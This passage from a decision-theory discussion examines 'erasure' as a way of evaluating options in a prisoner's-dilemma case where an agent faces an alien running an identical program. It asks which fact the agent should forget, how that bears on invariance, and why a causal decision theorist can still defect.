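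Erasure is a uniform method because it removes the information that distinguishes the chosen option from the others before evaluating any of them. Whether it satisfies invariance depends on what we erase. In the alien program example, suppose the agent knows both that the alien will cooperate and that the alien's program is identical to its own. Together, these facts imply that the agent will cooperate, so we have to erase one of them.

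If the agent forgets what the alien will do, it knows only that the two moves will match, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, whichever move the shared program makes. If the agent instead forgets that the programs are identical, it still knows that the alien will cooperate, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3. If the shared program defected, the agent would know that the alien will defect, and cooperating would be worth 0 and defecting 1. The values change in this second case because the fact the agent keeps, the alien's move, depends on the agent's own choice.

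Leong made a similar point with two people who each choose A or B. If one of them learns that the other will choose the same option as she does, she has good reason to think that the two choices are linked. Learning only that the other will choose A gives her no reason to think so, even though both pieces of information can be true at once.

Invariance therefore favours forgetting the alien's move and remembering that the programs are the same, which leads to cooperation. A defender of CDT can accept that the values change and still defect, because defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating whether the shared program cooperates or defects.
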